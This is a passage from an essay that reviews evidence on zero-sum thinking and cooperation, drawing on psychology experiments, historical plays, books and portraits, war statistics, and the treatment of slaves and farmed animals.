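Some psychologists believe zero-sum thinking comes naturally because it helped our ancestors survive. Nomads couldn't accumulate much wealth, so they competed for what there was. Those who suspected that other people's gains came at their expense would have watched more closely how the group divided a kill, and might have got a larger share. On this view, people inherited the suspicion from ancestors who lived with scarce food, and it makes less sense in an economy that can grow.

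Davidai and Tepper object that a belief which evolved in such conditions should be strongest in situations that resemble them. Swapping goods is presumably older than buying them, but people are less likely to think that one side wins and the other loses in a swap than in a purchase. Johnson and colleagues use the same result against a different evolutionary theory, that people find money confusing because their minds evolved to understand barter. If that were true, people should notice mutual gains most easily in swaps, but they notice them less than in purchases. Both objections work because participants often thought that a swap left both people where they started.

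Neither objection is decisive, because barter may be a poor model of ancestral exchange. The Ju/'hoansi's gifts to partners in distant camps, for instance, have little in common with trading a bottle of soy sauce for a bottle of vinegar. Those gifts also cast doubt on the premise that foragers mostly faced zero-sum competition.

Variation is a bigger problem for the evolutionary account. An inherited tendency doesn't explain why a person applies zero-sum thinking to some subjects and not others, or why, as Davidai and Tepper note, zero-sum beliefs about trade become more and less common over time. The account can still hold if people inherited a response to certain conditions. But then zero-sum belief could become rarer when those conditions improve and return when they get worse, without any change in human nature.

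### Threat and scarcity

Davidai and Tepper argue that people are more prone to zero-sum belief when they feel threatened, when resources seem scarce, and when they don't stop to think.

In several of the reviewed experiments, researchers changed one of these conditions and measured the effect. Participants became more zero-sum after reading a dire economic forecast or being prompted to compare themselves with someone financially successful. Many Americans think China gains at the United States' expense, but they are less inclined to think it gains at the expense of other countries, where they have no personal stake. Telling them the United States is ahead of China made them see relations between the two as less zero-sum.

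In each of these cases, perception alone was enough to produce the effect, since the researchers did not change how much there was to share. A rich society could therefore become more zero-sum in its attitudes without getting poorer, if its members felt that others were overtaking them.

Zero-sum belief also varies by subject. Davidai and Tepper report that conservatives are more likely to think that immigrants gain at citizens' expense, while liberals are more likely to think that higher profits mean lower wages. When men perceive discrimination against men, they become more likely to think that women gain at men's expense, but their general view of society doesn't become more zero-sum. *Zero-sum mindset and its discontents* (Andrews Fearon, Götz and colleagues, 2021) reports that a sample of 821 Americans agreed much more with zero-sum statements about the economy than with those about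 life in general.

The American survey did find a general outlook. But evidence that Europeans stopped thinking of trade as zero-sum doesn't show that they stopped thinking of religion, race or marriage that way.

Zero-sum belief may also reinforce itself. Andrews Fearon and colleagues showed the same 821 people short sentences such as "Someone bumps into you", each followed by a word such as "accidental" or "aggressive", and asked whether the two were related. People with a stronger zero-sum mindset were more likely to see hostility. The link accounts for only about 6% of the variation, and the researchers accept that it probably runs both ways. If it does, people who expect hostility may respond in kind and provoke real hostility, which could strengthen their zero-sum belief.

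### Status

Most of these studies treat zero-sum belief as a mistake. It is harder to call the belief a mistake when it concerns status, because one person can rise in rank only if someone else falls. Respect is less limited, since two colleagues can come to admire each other more without anyone losing.

Patricia Andrews-Fearon and Shai Davidai studied the effects of believing that one person's rise in status means another's fall. According to Davidai and Tepper, this belief made people more willing to seek status by dominance, including aggression and coercion, but no more willing to seek it in socially acceptable ways.

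That result means correct zero-sum beliefs can cause trouble as well as false ones. If ten people in a workplace are competing for one senior post, telling them that success is not zero-sum won't be very convincing. Creating more than one way to earn respect might help.

### Competition in 13 societies

If zero-sum belief matters for history, it should affect what people do. Jin, Romano and colleagues (2025) measured both belief and behaviour in *Honour, competition and cooperation across 13 societies*. They recruited 3,371 people in countries including Egypt, Italy, Japan, Morocco and the United States, and paid them according to their decisions in two games against strangers from the same society.

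In the contest game, each of two players starts with 10 units and can put some into a fight. Both lose whatever they put in. The player who puts in more keeps the rest of their own units and takes the rest of the opponent's. If A puts in 6 and B puts in 4, A ends up with 4 + 6 = 10 and B with nothing. If neither had fought, each would have kept 10. Jin and colleagues describe contests like this as zero-sum, but the total falls from 20 to 10 in this example, so the game is non-zero-sum.

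The cooperation game also gives each player 10 units. If the two contribute less than 12 in total, they lose their contributions. If they contribute at least 12 but less than 16, each receives 10. If they contribute at least 16, each receives 15, so two players who put in 8 each finish with 2 + 15 = 17.

On average, people put 64% of their money into the contest and 62% into the cooperation game. The study mainly concerned honour, meaning a concern with reputation, toughness and the good name of one's family. People who thought their society valued honour competed slightly more and also tended to cooperate slightly more.

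Participants also rated the eight statements about life as a zero-sum game that researchers had used with students around the world. Once the analysis took honour into account, zero-sum belief did not predict how hard people competed. A belief score one standard deviation higher went with a difference of −0.001 standard deviations in competition (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.03). A comparison across the 13 societies found no link either, but with so few societies it could have detected only a fairly strong one.

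The individual result is precise enough to be surprising. One possible reason is that players knew the exact payoffs. A general zero-sum belief may matter more when people have to guess whether a newcomer's shop will take their customers or bring more people to the street. The analysis also measures only the effect of zero-sum belief beyond that of the honour measures, which might already capture some of it. The stakes were also low, since one unit was worth the price of 100 grams of flour and each player had the equivalent of a kilogram at stake.

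People who competed more also cooperated more, and the association was strong. The same people may care about both, or some participants may have liked putting money into things, since both competing and cooperating required it. Either way, a society can become more cooperative without becoming less competitive.

### Sixty years of social dilemmas

Experimenters have run games like these since the 1950s, so researchers can look for a trend in behaviour. *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* (Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues, 2022) combined 511 experiments from 1956 to 2017, all of which used social dilemmas, a family of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. The experiments involved more than 63,000 Americans, according to Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's *People have become more cooperative in the last 60 years* (2022).

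The researchers expected cooperation to have fallen, but it had risen slightly. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni, quoted in Harvard Gazette (2023), put the increase at 10 percent. If 40% of people cooperated at the start, that could mean 44% at the end, or 50% if he meant percentage points, and either would be a modest rise over 61 years.

Yuan and colleagues found that cooperation tended to rise as Americans became richer and more urban, as more of them lived alone, and as incomes became more unequal. Some of these links have plausible explanations. For example, people who live alone in cities constantly have to deal with strangers, and may get better at it. But almost anything that increased steadily between 1956 and 2017 will be correlated with cooperation, whether or not it made people more cooperative.

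Wealth could also affect cooperation without much change in people's attitudes. A student who can easily afford to lose five dollars risks less by trusting a stranger, so the stakes may feel smaller than they did in 1956 even if the game's rules are the same.

Cooperation also rose in China, and faster than in the United States, according to *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which combined 254 studies of 29,249 people from 1999 to 2019. Income, city living, university education and internet use rose over the same years. Yet Chinese students gave more zero-sum answers than the international average in the student surveys. Those surveys don't show whether the students' beliefs were changing, but a fairly zero-sum outlook evidently didn't stop cooperation from rising.

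Most of the American participants were college students. The supplement to *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* separately analyses student samples with an average age between 18 and 28. This compares young people in one decade with young people in another, which the surveys of zero-sum belief could not do, so ageing can't explain a rise in cooperation among these students.

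But some of the rise may reflect a change in who goes to college, because students in 1956 were a much smaller and more privileged group than students in 2017. Experimenters also changed their methods over the years, and a meta-analysis can adjust only for the changes the original papers recorded. Factory workers or farmers might show a different trend or no trend.

Because the stakes are small, these games leave open the more important question of whether people cooperate when they have a lot to lose. Someone who shares a few dollars with an anonymous classmate might not vote for a housing development that lowers the value of her home. The games also don't show how people behave when their interests conflict over land or power, because the experimenter supplies the money and nobody has to give up anything they already owned.

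The safest conclusion is that Americans became a little more willing to cooperate with strangers when they had little to lose by being wrong. The period begins well after industrialisation, so even this conclusion does not cover the change from peasant to modern life.

### The illusion of moral decline

Yuan and colleagues noted that while Americans cooperated more over the same decades, they came to expect less cooperation from other people.

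Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert found a similar mismatch in *The illusion of moral decline*, a 2023 paper in *Nature*. They collected 177 opinion polls of more than 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019. In 84% of the polls, most respondents said that people were becoming less moral, and this share was about the same whatever the year. In surveys from 59 other countries, the figure was 86%.

If morality had been falling all that time, people should also have reported steadily worse behaviour in those around them. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Bownds (2023), they did not. Mastroianni and Gilbert conclude that the moral decline is an illusion.

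They attribute it to attention and memory. Bad behaviour gets more notice than good behaviour, in the news and in conversation, so the present looks bad. The feelings attached to bad memories also fade faster than those attached to good ones, so the past looks better than it felt at the time. In support of the memory explanation, PsyPost (2023) reports that people tended to see a decline in the years since their own birth but not in the years before it, which they couldn't remember.

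The stable reports are weaker evidence about morality itself, because people's standards may have changed. The same rating could describe kinder behaviour if people expect better treatment than their grandparents did, or worse behaviour if they have got used to rudeness. The American social-dilemma experiments avoid this problem by recording what people do, and they also show no decline.

The study establishes more firmly that people are bad at judging moral trends. In 1950 or 2020, people would say that neighbours used to help each other and now think only of themselves, whether or not it was true. The same bias could affect memories of how zero-sum life used to be, and an older person's recollection that everyone used to cooperate is very weak evidence against the claim that people have become more cooperative.

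## Plays, books, portraits and war records as evidence of past attitudes

Nobody surveyed the public before the twentieth century, and memory is a poor guide to how people used to think. Plays, books and paintings at least date from the period being studied. Researchers can now search thousands of them by computer, and some have used them to trace attitudes over several centuries. Others use records of killing, reasoning that people who see more to gain from each other will fight less.

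### Cooperation on the stage

Mauricio Martins and Nicolas Baumard wanted to know whether people came to value cooperation before the first modern revolutions or only afterwards. According to ENS's *The psychological origins of the first modern revolutions* (2020), a page from their institute in Paris, they studied about two thousand English and French plays spanning three hundred years and tracked the ratio between words about cooperation and words about domination.

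Most of the effort goes into choosing which words to count. Martins and Baumard (2022), in *How to Develop Reliable Instruments to Measure the Cultural Evolution of Preferences*, recommend starting with terms from modern questionnaires and dictionaries, then using a program that finds which words appear in similar contexts in the old texts. For example, a modern dictionary gives "brawn" as a synonym for strength, but in their texts it appears in similar contexts to "veal", "gingerbread" and "lobster", so they would leave it out. They suggest scoring each text as (C − D)/(C + D), where C is the number of cooperation words and D is the number of domination words. A play with 60 cooperation words and 40 domination words scores 0.2, and so does a play half as long with 30 and 20.

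Cooperation words became more common relative to domination words in both England and France, and the shift was faster in the years before the English Civil War of 1642 and the French Revolution of 1789. Income per head also tended to rise before the vocabulary changed. Martins's explanation is that people who are sure of their next meal can put effort into relationships that benefit them later.

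All this assumes that plays reflect what authors and audiences wanted, and the audiences changed. Parliament closed the theatres in 1642, and when they reopened in 1660, the king licensed only two companies in London, which played to a smaller and richer public. The mix of plays also affects the average score. Martins and Baumard suggest checking a measure by seeing whether it finds more violence in tragedies than in comedies. The check is sensible, but a measure that passes it will give a higher average score whenever theatres put on more comedies, unless the analysis adjusts for the mix.

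Word counts also don't record who is speaking or why. Characters in *Othello* repeatedly call Iago honest while he ruins them. Martins and Baumard would put "loyalty" and "duty" on the word list for authoritarianism, where a friend's loyalty to a friend counts the same as a subject's loyalty to a king. Even a perfect count would measure how characters treat each other, not whether they think wealth can grow.

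American books show the opposite trend. *Kind words in language* (Bownds, 2017) reposts a summary of work by Rumen Iliev and colleagues, who found that American English's preference for positive words over negative ones has weakened since 1800. They suggest this reflects a decline in social cohesion. They studied a different country, a later period and a different kind of word, so both teams could be right. But Americans became many times richer over those two centuries, so their books should have become more generous if wealth reliably had that effect.

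### Progress in print

Books about science and industry are more relevant. In *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress*, Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues (2026) analysed 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. They classified them by their use of the language of science, religion and political economy (the old name for economics), and measured how strongly each expressed a belief in progress.

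Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues found that the languages of science and religion began to separate in the mid-eighteenth century. In an earlier version of the paper (2023), they also reported that works combining science with political economy became more progress-oriented during the Enlightenment, and that works using industrial language were more progress-oriented from the seventeenth century onwards, especially those that also drew on science and political economy.

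Of the three kinds of artefact, these books give the best evidence about zero-sum belief, because an author can't consistently believe both that better methods can keep raising output and that the total is fixed. If such optimism was already growing in the seventeenth century, it came before sustained economic growth, so the experience of growth can't have started it. This fits the survey evidence, in which growth during people's youth had only a small effect on their beliefs.

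However, someone can believe in progress at home and still think that nations gain only at each other's expense. An English pamphleteer might recommend better looms so that England could take the cloth trade from the Dutch. Adam Smith was still complaining in 1776 that nations thought this way about trade, although Almelhem and colleagues find that industrial writing had by then been progress-minded for a century or more.

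It's also unclear how many people shared the optimism in these books. In 1700, most people in England could not sign their names. Some kinds of book are also optimistic by nature. For example, people who write manuals on draining marshes think marshes are worth draining. As printers published more manuals, the average book could become more progress-oriented without anyone changing their mind.

The dates are less secure than they look. In the earlier version, which used 173,031 works, science and religion began to separate in the late seventeenth century. The published version puts the split at least half a century later. The separation appears in both versions, but such a large change in its date is a reason to be cautious about the other dates too.

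### Trustworthy faces

Safra, Chevallier and colleagues (2020) studied portraits in *Tracking historical changes in perceived trustworthiness in Western Europe using machine learning*. They trained a program on computer-generated faces that other researchers had designed to look more or less trustworthy. The program detects muscle movements, such as those in a smile, and uses them to predict how trustworthy a viewer would find the face.

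They applied it to 1,962 paintings in Britain's National Portrait Gallery, dating from 1505 to 2016, and to 4,106 portraits from 19 Western European countries in the online Web Gallery of Art. Predicted trustworthiness rose in both collections. It was more closely related to income per head than to the date, and changes in income preceded changes in predicted trustworthiness by about twenty years. Democracy did not predict how trustworthy the faces looked once the analysis controlled for the date.

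The program's scores match human ratings of real faces only weakly. On computer-generated faces that were not used in training, the scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the intended trustworthiness. On photographs of real people, their correlation with human ratings was only 0.22, so they accounted for about 5% of the variation. Safra and her team say a low correlation is to be expected, because the program ignores hair and skin and is designed to capture only what viewers' impressions have in common.

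They also tested it on 2,277 selfies from six cities, and found that faces looked more trustworthy where surveys showed more trust. But the measure of trust has only six values, one for each city's country, so the effective sample is much smaller than 2,277. Cities such as Bangkok and Berlin also differ in many ways besides trust.

*Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?* (Spanton and Guest, 2022) compares the method to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces. It also points out that looking trustworthy, being trustworthy and trusting other people are different things. The training faces were all white, and the program imitates the judgements of mostly modern Western viewers, whose impressions may differ from a Tudor courtier's. The sitters were mostly rich men. In a 2022 correction, Safra and her co-authors accepted that they had used words such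 as "trustworthiness" inaccurately, and said that the program estimates only how viewers would rate a face.

The average portrait could also have come to look more trustworthy because more middle-class people had their portraits painted over time and wanted to look agreeable, even if no class had changed. Guillou, Safra and Baumard (2023), in *Using portraits to quantify the changes of generalized social trust*, therefore collected portraits of European sovereigns and their spouses. Their first sample of 421 failed a check they had set in advance, because it did not reproduce the known tendency for women's and younger people's faces to look more trustworthy. They widened the search and collected 966 portraits, which passed the check. In this larger sample, predicted trustworthiness rose by a little more than a tenth of a standard deviation per century.

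They also ran the program on 2,291 portraits from the Palace of Versailles and found no change over time. Too small a sample is unlikely to explain this, because they calculated that 750 portraits would nearly always be enough to detect a rise like the one in the National Portrait Gallery.

The rise appears in three collections but not in a fourth, large one. Where it does appear, its causes may have little to do with trust. The historian Colin Jones has linked the arrival of the open-mouthed smile in eighteenth-century Paris partly to better dentistry. A king's job also changed from leading armies to opening hospitals, which calls for a friendlier face.

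Of the three sources, portraits are the least direct evidence of zero-sum belief, because even someone who cheats others has reason to look honest. Baumard is an author of both the study of plays and the study of portraits, and the two share the theory that wealth makes people more cooperative. Their apparent agreement is therefore weaker evidence than similar findings from independent teams using other methods would be.

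### Pinker on violence

Killings are better recorded than attitudes. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker argued that violence of nearly every kind has declined. His most relevant data here are on homicide in Europe and deaths in battle worldwide. For homicide, he used figures that the criminologist Manuel Eisner had gathered from court and coroners' records. Rates fell by a factor of between ten and fifty from the late Middle Ages to the twentieth century. In England they fell from roughly 20 killings a year per 100,000 people to about 1. Deaths in battle fell from more than 20 a year per 100,000 people worldwide around 1950 to less than 1 in the 2000s.

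Pinker gives several causes, including the escalator of reasoning, an idea he takes from Singer. He explains the role of states and trade in terms of payoffs, using a table he calls the Pacifist's Dilemma. The two farmers who could trade or raid illustrate it. These are A's results, first in the original game and then with two changes.

| | B trades | B raids |
|---|---|---|
| **A trades** | +3 | −3 |
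| **A raids** | +4 | −2 |
| **A raids, and a state fines raiders 2** | +2 | −4 |
| **A trades, and mutual trade pays twice as much** | +6 | −3 |

With the fine, each farmer does better to trade whatever the other does, so both trade. If the profits double but there is no fine, each does better to trade if he expects the other to trade, but still does better to raid if he expects a raid. Farmers who already trade then have reason to continue, but two who distrust each other can keep raiding.

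This difference matters because one of Pinker's two series concerns people inside a country, who live under a state that can punish them, and the other concerns countries, which have no state above them. Peace between countries therefore has to depend more on trade, fear of retaliation and what they expect of each other.

The homicide series is stronger evidence than the war series. Modern surgeons save many people who would once have died of their wounds, but most of the fall in homicide came before surgery was much use. The fall is also too large to be explained by errors in the rough medieval population figures. It can't be luck either, because a homicide rate adds up many separate killings and no single one changes it much, whereas one large war can greatly change the war series.

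### How long a peace has to last

A few enormous wars cause a large share of all battle deaths. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) studied the 95 interstate wars that began from 1823 to 2003. Among those with at least 7,061 battle deaths, he found that the probability of a war killing x people is proportional to x^−1.53, so wars above a given death toll become about 30% as likely when that toll is multiplied by ten (10^−0.53 ≈ 0.3). Of every 100 wars that kill at least 10,000 people, about 30 kill at least 100,000, about 9 kill at least a million and two or three kill at least ten million.

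Statisticians call this a heavy tail. Clauset gives the example that if Americans' heights followed this pattern with the same average as now, most people would be tiny and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone could pass a great many short people and still know little about the height of the tallest person yet to come.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, applied the same reasoning to 565 conflicts over two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 deaths. The conflicts included civil wars and some mass killings by governments. The average gap between conflicts that killed at least five million people was 93 years, so they thought sixty years without one proved very little.

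A short calculation shows why. Suppose such conflicts arrive at random at a constant rate, with an average wait of T years. The chance of seeing none for t years is then

e^(−t/T)

With T = 93 and t = 60, this comes to 52%, so a quiet spell of that length is unsurprising. The chance falls below 5% only after about 280 years of quiet.

The average gap of 93 years may be too long for today, because there were far fewer people to kill for most of those two thousand years. If the true average is now 40 years, the chance of a sixty-year gap is 22%. That makes the recent gap somewhat more surprising, but it could still easily be luck.

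How past wars rank depends on whether one counts deaths or deaths per head of world population. Cirillo and Taleb's middle estimate for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China is 13 million dead, out of a world population of about 240 million. The same share of the 2015 population would be about 390 million people. The Second World War killed 73 million, equivalent to about 230 million in 2015, so the rebellion was deadlier per head. But the toll of 13 million may be ten times too high. Historians estimated it from tax records, which may list fewer people after the rebellion partly because there were fewer tax collectors to count them.

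According to *Organized violence as a never-ending story?*, Pinker acknowledged this uncertainty, writing that we will never really know which century was the worst. He prefers rates because they show the risk to an ordinary person, which seems right if the question is how dangerous life was. Clauset objects to using them to judge whether the causes of war have changed. Dividing by world population assumes that more people in Canada should mean more deaths in a war in Yemen. Since population has grown so much, the rate will nearly always appear to fall, even if wars remain as frequent and deadly as ever.

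Clauset tested the period after the Second World War directly. He called a war large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, which put it in the deadliest quarter of wars.

| Wars beginning in | Large wars | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 (part of the period above) | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

He then simulated many alternative histories in which the chance of a large war never changed. Of these, 62% had a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, so the post-war peace is quite ordinary by this standard.

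The 62% is high partly because the quiet stretch could fall anywhere in the record. At the average rate for the whole period, a given 64-year period would have about a 15% chance of five or fewer large wars. At the rate before 1940, the chance is just over 5%, which is close to the level at which researchers usually start to take a change seriously. Clauset's approach is fairer in one respect, because people started talking about a long peace only after they had noticed one. But the result depends heavily on whether one fixes the period in advance and which rate of war one uses.

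Clauset also estimated that if large wars kept starting at the post-war rate, the peace would have to last about another hundred years, until around 2100, before it could be distinguished from chance. Even with no large wars at all after 2003, that date would come only a few decades earlier.

Large wars have been half as frequent since 1940 as before. If the change is real, it has saved a great many lives, but a statistical test would still need about 160 years to confirm it. Clauset says he can rule out a dramatic change but not a smaller one. Cirillo and Taleb claim more than their data support when they write that their basic results are enough to refute the statistical case for a more peaceful world. Elsewhere in the same paper, they say more carefully that the data are evidence neither for nor against a structural change.

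Other statisticians do find a change. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists studies that place a turning point for wars around 1950 or in 1965. One of those studies also includes the 1830s, 1910 and 1994 as candidates. With so many possible dates, it's difficult to tell a real change from a period of relative peace that happened by chance.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller was more sceptical than Clauset. According to a reviewer for Law & Liberty, he examined how deadly wars are, how strongly the usual causes of war still lead to it, and how often states start conflicts. He found no long-term decline in any of them. In the 2021 edition of *Only the Dead*, Braumoeller accepts that conflicts between states became less frequent after the Cold War, but they had become steadily more frequent for nearly two centuries before that.

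People have also mistaken a lull in war for a lasting trend before. In the 1850s, the historian Henry Thomas Buckle wrote that wars had long been growing rarer and that Britain had just had almost forty years of peace (quoted by Cirillo in *Forecasting*, 2020). The Crimean War had already begun, but he treated it as an interruption. The First World War began about sixty years later.

### The figures for 2025

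Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), a summary from the main project that counts deaths in conflict, reports 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, compared with two in 2023. Organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people, including at least 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine. That war's deaths in this one year were more than three times Clauset's threshold for a large war.

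Within that total, killings of civilians by governments and armed groups rose especially fast, from 14,200 in 2024 to 76,500 in 2025, according to *Conflict trends*, a report from the Peace Research Institute Oslo. The main reason was the war in Sudan, where a paramilitary force massacred civilians after capturing the city of El Fasher.

*Conflict Trends* (Rustad 2026) estimates about 153,000 battle deaths in conflicts that involve a state, the measure comparable to Pinker's series. With a world population of roughly 8.2 billion, that is 1.9 deaths per 100,000 people, at least twice the rate of the 2000s but less than a tenth of the rate around 1950. Anyone who considers sixty quiet years weak evidence should be equally cautious about concluding from a few violent ones that the long peace has ended.

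### Less violence with the same beliefs

Even if Pinker is right about everything that has happened, it wouldn't follow that people's beliefs have become less zero-sum. Two farmers who face a fine for raiding each other will trade even if each still believes that anything the other gains is his own loss.

Policing may have reduced homicide in a similar way. Many medieval killings began with an insult or a quarrel over property. As royal courts grew stronger, killing became riskier and suing became easier, and the English of the late sixteenth century went to court in very large numbers. Two neighbours who sue each other over a strip of land are much less likely to die than two who fight with knives, but still only one of them can have the land, and lawyers' fees leave them with less between them than they had before.

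Deterrence can do the same between countries. During the Cold War, the American and Soviet governments often treated a gain for the other side as a loss for their own, and backed opposing sides in wars in Asia and Africa. They avoided a direct war largely because each could destroy the other. They had to recognise that such a war would be terrible for both, so they can't have thought the contest was zero-sum in every respect. But they could recognise this without believing that both countries could prosper.

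In *Only the dead*, Braumoeller (2019) similarly attributes the peaceful periods he does find to international orders, meaning shared expectations about how states will behave, rather than to the spread of humanitarian values. The European powers built one after Napoleon's defeat, and Western countries built another after 1945. A government can follow an order's rules because it expects others to enforce them, and stop when it no longer expects that.

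Positive-sum beliefs can also spread without preventing war. In 1909, the English journalist Norman Angell argued that trade and credit had made the great powers so interdependent that even the winner of a war between them would end up poorer. His book, soon retitled *The Great Illusion*, sold widely and was translated into many languages, but the great powers still went to war in 1914.

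## How people have treated animals and human outsiders

The governments that went to war in 1914 could negotiate and trade with one another, and could fight back if attacked. If peace is to extend to very different kinds of beings, it will have to include some that can do little of this. The closest precedents are how societies have treated animals and the people they regarded as outsiders, especially slaves.

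### Measuring the moral circle

Singer holds that reasoning widens the moral circle, but for decades nobody had a good way to measure that circle. *Moral expansiveness short form* explains that early studies only asked whether or not a being was inside it. Crimston and colleagues introduced a graded measure, the Moral Expansiveness Scale, in *Moral expansiveness* (2016). The scale lists 30 entities, three from each of ten categories such as family and friends, villains, and plants. Respondents place each entity in the inner circle of their moral concern (3 points), the outer circle (2), the fringes (1) or outside (0), so totals run from 0 to 90. Someone who puts chickens on the fringes thinks they deserve minimal concern, but feels no personal responsibility for how people treat them.

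People who scored higher on the scale were more willing to put humanitarian and environmental concerns ahead of their own and their country's interests. Higher scores also predicted volunteering, so the scale reflects behavior as well as stated attitudes.

*Moral Expansiveness Around the World* (Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues, 2022) covered 36 countries and found smaller moral circles among people who trusted others less and who saw more economic inequality around them. The standard statistical measure of income inequality was unrelated to the size of people's moral circles. This fits the experiments in which the impression of scarcity alone made people more zero-sum.

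The size of people's moral circles also depends on how the question is asked. *Expanding the moral circle* (Laham, 2009) found in three studies that people who chose which entities to exclude ended up with larger circles than people who chose which to include.

None of this shows that moral circles have grown over time. The scale is only ten years old, so it can't measure attitudes in earlier centuries. Psychologists often state the historical expansion as a fact, but Kirkland and colleagues support it by citing Singer, Pinker and earlier psychologists, and *Toward a psychology of moral expansiveness* (Crimston, 2018) credits it to "theorists". Even repeated surveys would have to separate differences between generations from changes that come with age. *The developmental origins of moral concern* reports that the circle widens as children grow up, while Marshall (2025) treats it as an open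 question whether concern for distant others expands or shrinks during childhood. The evidence for a long-term expansion therefore has to come from laws and behaviour.

### Abolition and animal protection

The abolition of slavery is the best example of people coming to treat human outsiders better. Slavery was legal in most large societies for most of recorded history. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and passed a law ending slavery in most of its colonies in 1833. Brazil was the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery, in 1888. No government now defends slavery in public, and employers who still use forced labour have to hide it.

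Abolition also gives Singer's explanation some support against Wright's. About 400,000 people in Britain signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792, and few of them can have expected to do business with the slaves. Historians disagree about how profitable the trade still was when Parliament banned it. But enslaved people had some power. They overthrew French rule in what became Haiti, and a large revolt in Jamaica in 1831–32 helped persuade Parliament that slavery was dangerous to keep. So fear probably caused some of the change that Singer attributes to argument.

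Animals can't organise a revolt, so laws protecting them are a cleaner test of people's concern for others. In 1822 Britain made it an offence to treat cattle, horses or sheep cruelly, and in 1835 it banned bull-baiting and cockfighting. The European Union has since outlawed barren battery cages for hens, and Britain recognised octopuses and crabs as sentient in a 2022 law. People gained little for themselves by passing these laws, so the laws are real evidence that concern has widened.

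Animal protection laws are weak evidence that concern for animals has become strong. A ban on bull-baiting requires most people to give up nothing, because they don't bait bulls. Protection is often missing where it would be expensive. The United States government, for example, doesn't apply its humane slaughter law to poultry, which make up the great majority of the land animals killed there.

### What has left the circle

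The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that the usual history of moral concern includes those who gained it and leaves out those who lost it. The Greeks, for example, consulted their gods on matters of state. Herodotus writes that the god Pan met an Athenian messenger on the road and complained that the city was neglecting him, and that the Athenians later made amends. The dead have lost even more than the gods. Families in many ancient societies fed their ancestors and held land partly on their behalf. Modern courts often refuse to enforce a dead person's instructions if they are meant to bind property forever. Europeans also ground up Egyptian mummies to make brown paint.

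One reply is that people stopped honouring gods and ancestors because they stopped believing that these beings existed or could be harmed. Gwern anticipates this by quoting C. S. Lewis, who denied that people had become kinder by no longer executing witches, since they had merely stopped believing in them. Lewis compared this to a man who stops setting mousetraps because he thinks the mice have gone, which doesn't make him humane. By this reasoning, dropping the gods doesn't count as a narrowing of moral concern, but some of the apparent expansion doesn't count as expansion either. If people treat pigs better because they have learned that pigs feel pain, their factual beliefs have changed, but their principles may not have.

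Another reason not to count the gods as a loss is that people thought gods and ancestors could reward and punish them. Gwern quotes the journalist Ryszard Kapuściński, who wrote that in the African beliefs he was describing, good relations with one's ancestors were a condition of a successful life. A farmer who sacrifices a goat to a god who might otherwise ruin his harvest is offering something closer to tribute than to charity. The disappearance of such offerings is therefore poor evidence of how people treat beings weaker than themselves.

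Prisoners are a better example because their existence is not in dispute. Gwern cites an estimate that at least 50,000 American men wake up in solitary confinement each day, and a Justice Department estimate that 216,000 people were sexually abused in detention in 2008. Prisons in earlier centuries were often terrible too, so these figures are clearer evidence that prisoners are neglected than that their treatment has become worse.

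Other groups have moved in and out of the circle of moral concern. Early Roman law required a father to kill a badly deformed baby, and Christianity later forbade this. Some northern European peoples made little use of judicial torture until the Romans conquered them, gave it up after Rome fell, took it up again when states revived Roman law, and later abandoned it. Attitudes have changed separately for each group, and for some groups the change has reversed, so a single circle that widens century by century describes this history poorly.

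### Eighty-eight billion land animals a year

Farming is the largest counterexample to a shift toward positive-sum attitudes. People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data. That is almost eleven for every person alive. The number slaughtered rose by about 1.85% in a year, while the human population rose by 0.87%, although growth in slaughter has been slowing over the longer run.

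Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* reports that the total has risen continuously for sixty years. The total leaves out animals such as the male chicks that the egg industry kills because they will never lay eggs. The United Nations data behind it measure fish only by weight, so nobody can add them to the count. Fish farms have produced more than wild fisheries since 2013.

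Most of the increase is in chickens. The average person ate 2.86 kg of chicken in 1961 and 16.96 kg in 2021, according to Sentient Media's *How many chickens are killed*. One cow provides as much meat as well over a hundred chickens, so a family that switches from beef to chicken can cause far more deaths without eating more meat. People now also slaughter 4.2 billion ducks a year, more than pigs, sheep and cows combined.

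The way people keep these animals has also changed. The trade news site Green Queen reports an estimate that 74% of the world's farmed land animals live on factory farms. These farms typically confine large numbers of animals in crowded indoor spaces. Breeders have also bred meat chickens to grow so fast that many have trouble walking.

The growth in the number of farmed chickens doesn't mean that people care less about chickens than they used to. Rising incomes and cheap feed explain most of it. A peasant in 1700 may have cared nothing for the hen he killed, and would have eaten chicken every day if he could have afforded it. Attitudes to animals may have softened while treatment of the average farmed animal became worse. But the claim that different kinds of beings will come to live together in peace depends on treatment, and humans have come to treat farmed animals much worse while getting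 better at cooperating with each other.

### Gains for the parties, losses for everyone else

Whether a deal is positive-sum depends on who counts as a party. Suppose a farmer and a shopper each gain 3 from the sale of a chicken, and the chicken loses 20 because of how it lived and died. The total is a gain of 6 if only the humans count, but a loss of 14 if the chicken counts too. These numbers are invented, but the total turns negative whenever the outsider loses more than the others gain.

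In the Atlantic slave trade, too, both buyer and seller usually expected to gain at each stage. African rulers and merchants sold captives for cloth, metal and guns. Ship captains sold those who survived the voyage to planters, who sold sugar and cotton to Europeans. Historians estimate that slave ships left Africa with about 12.5 million people and that nearly 2 million of them died on the way.

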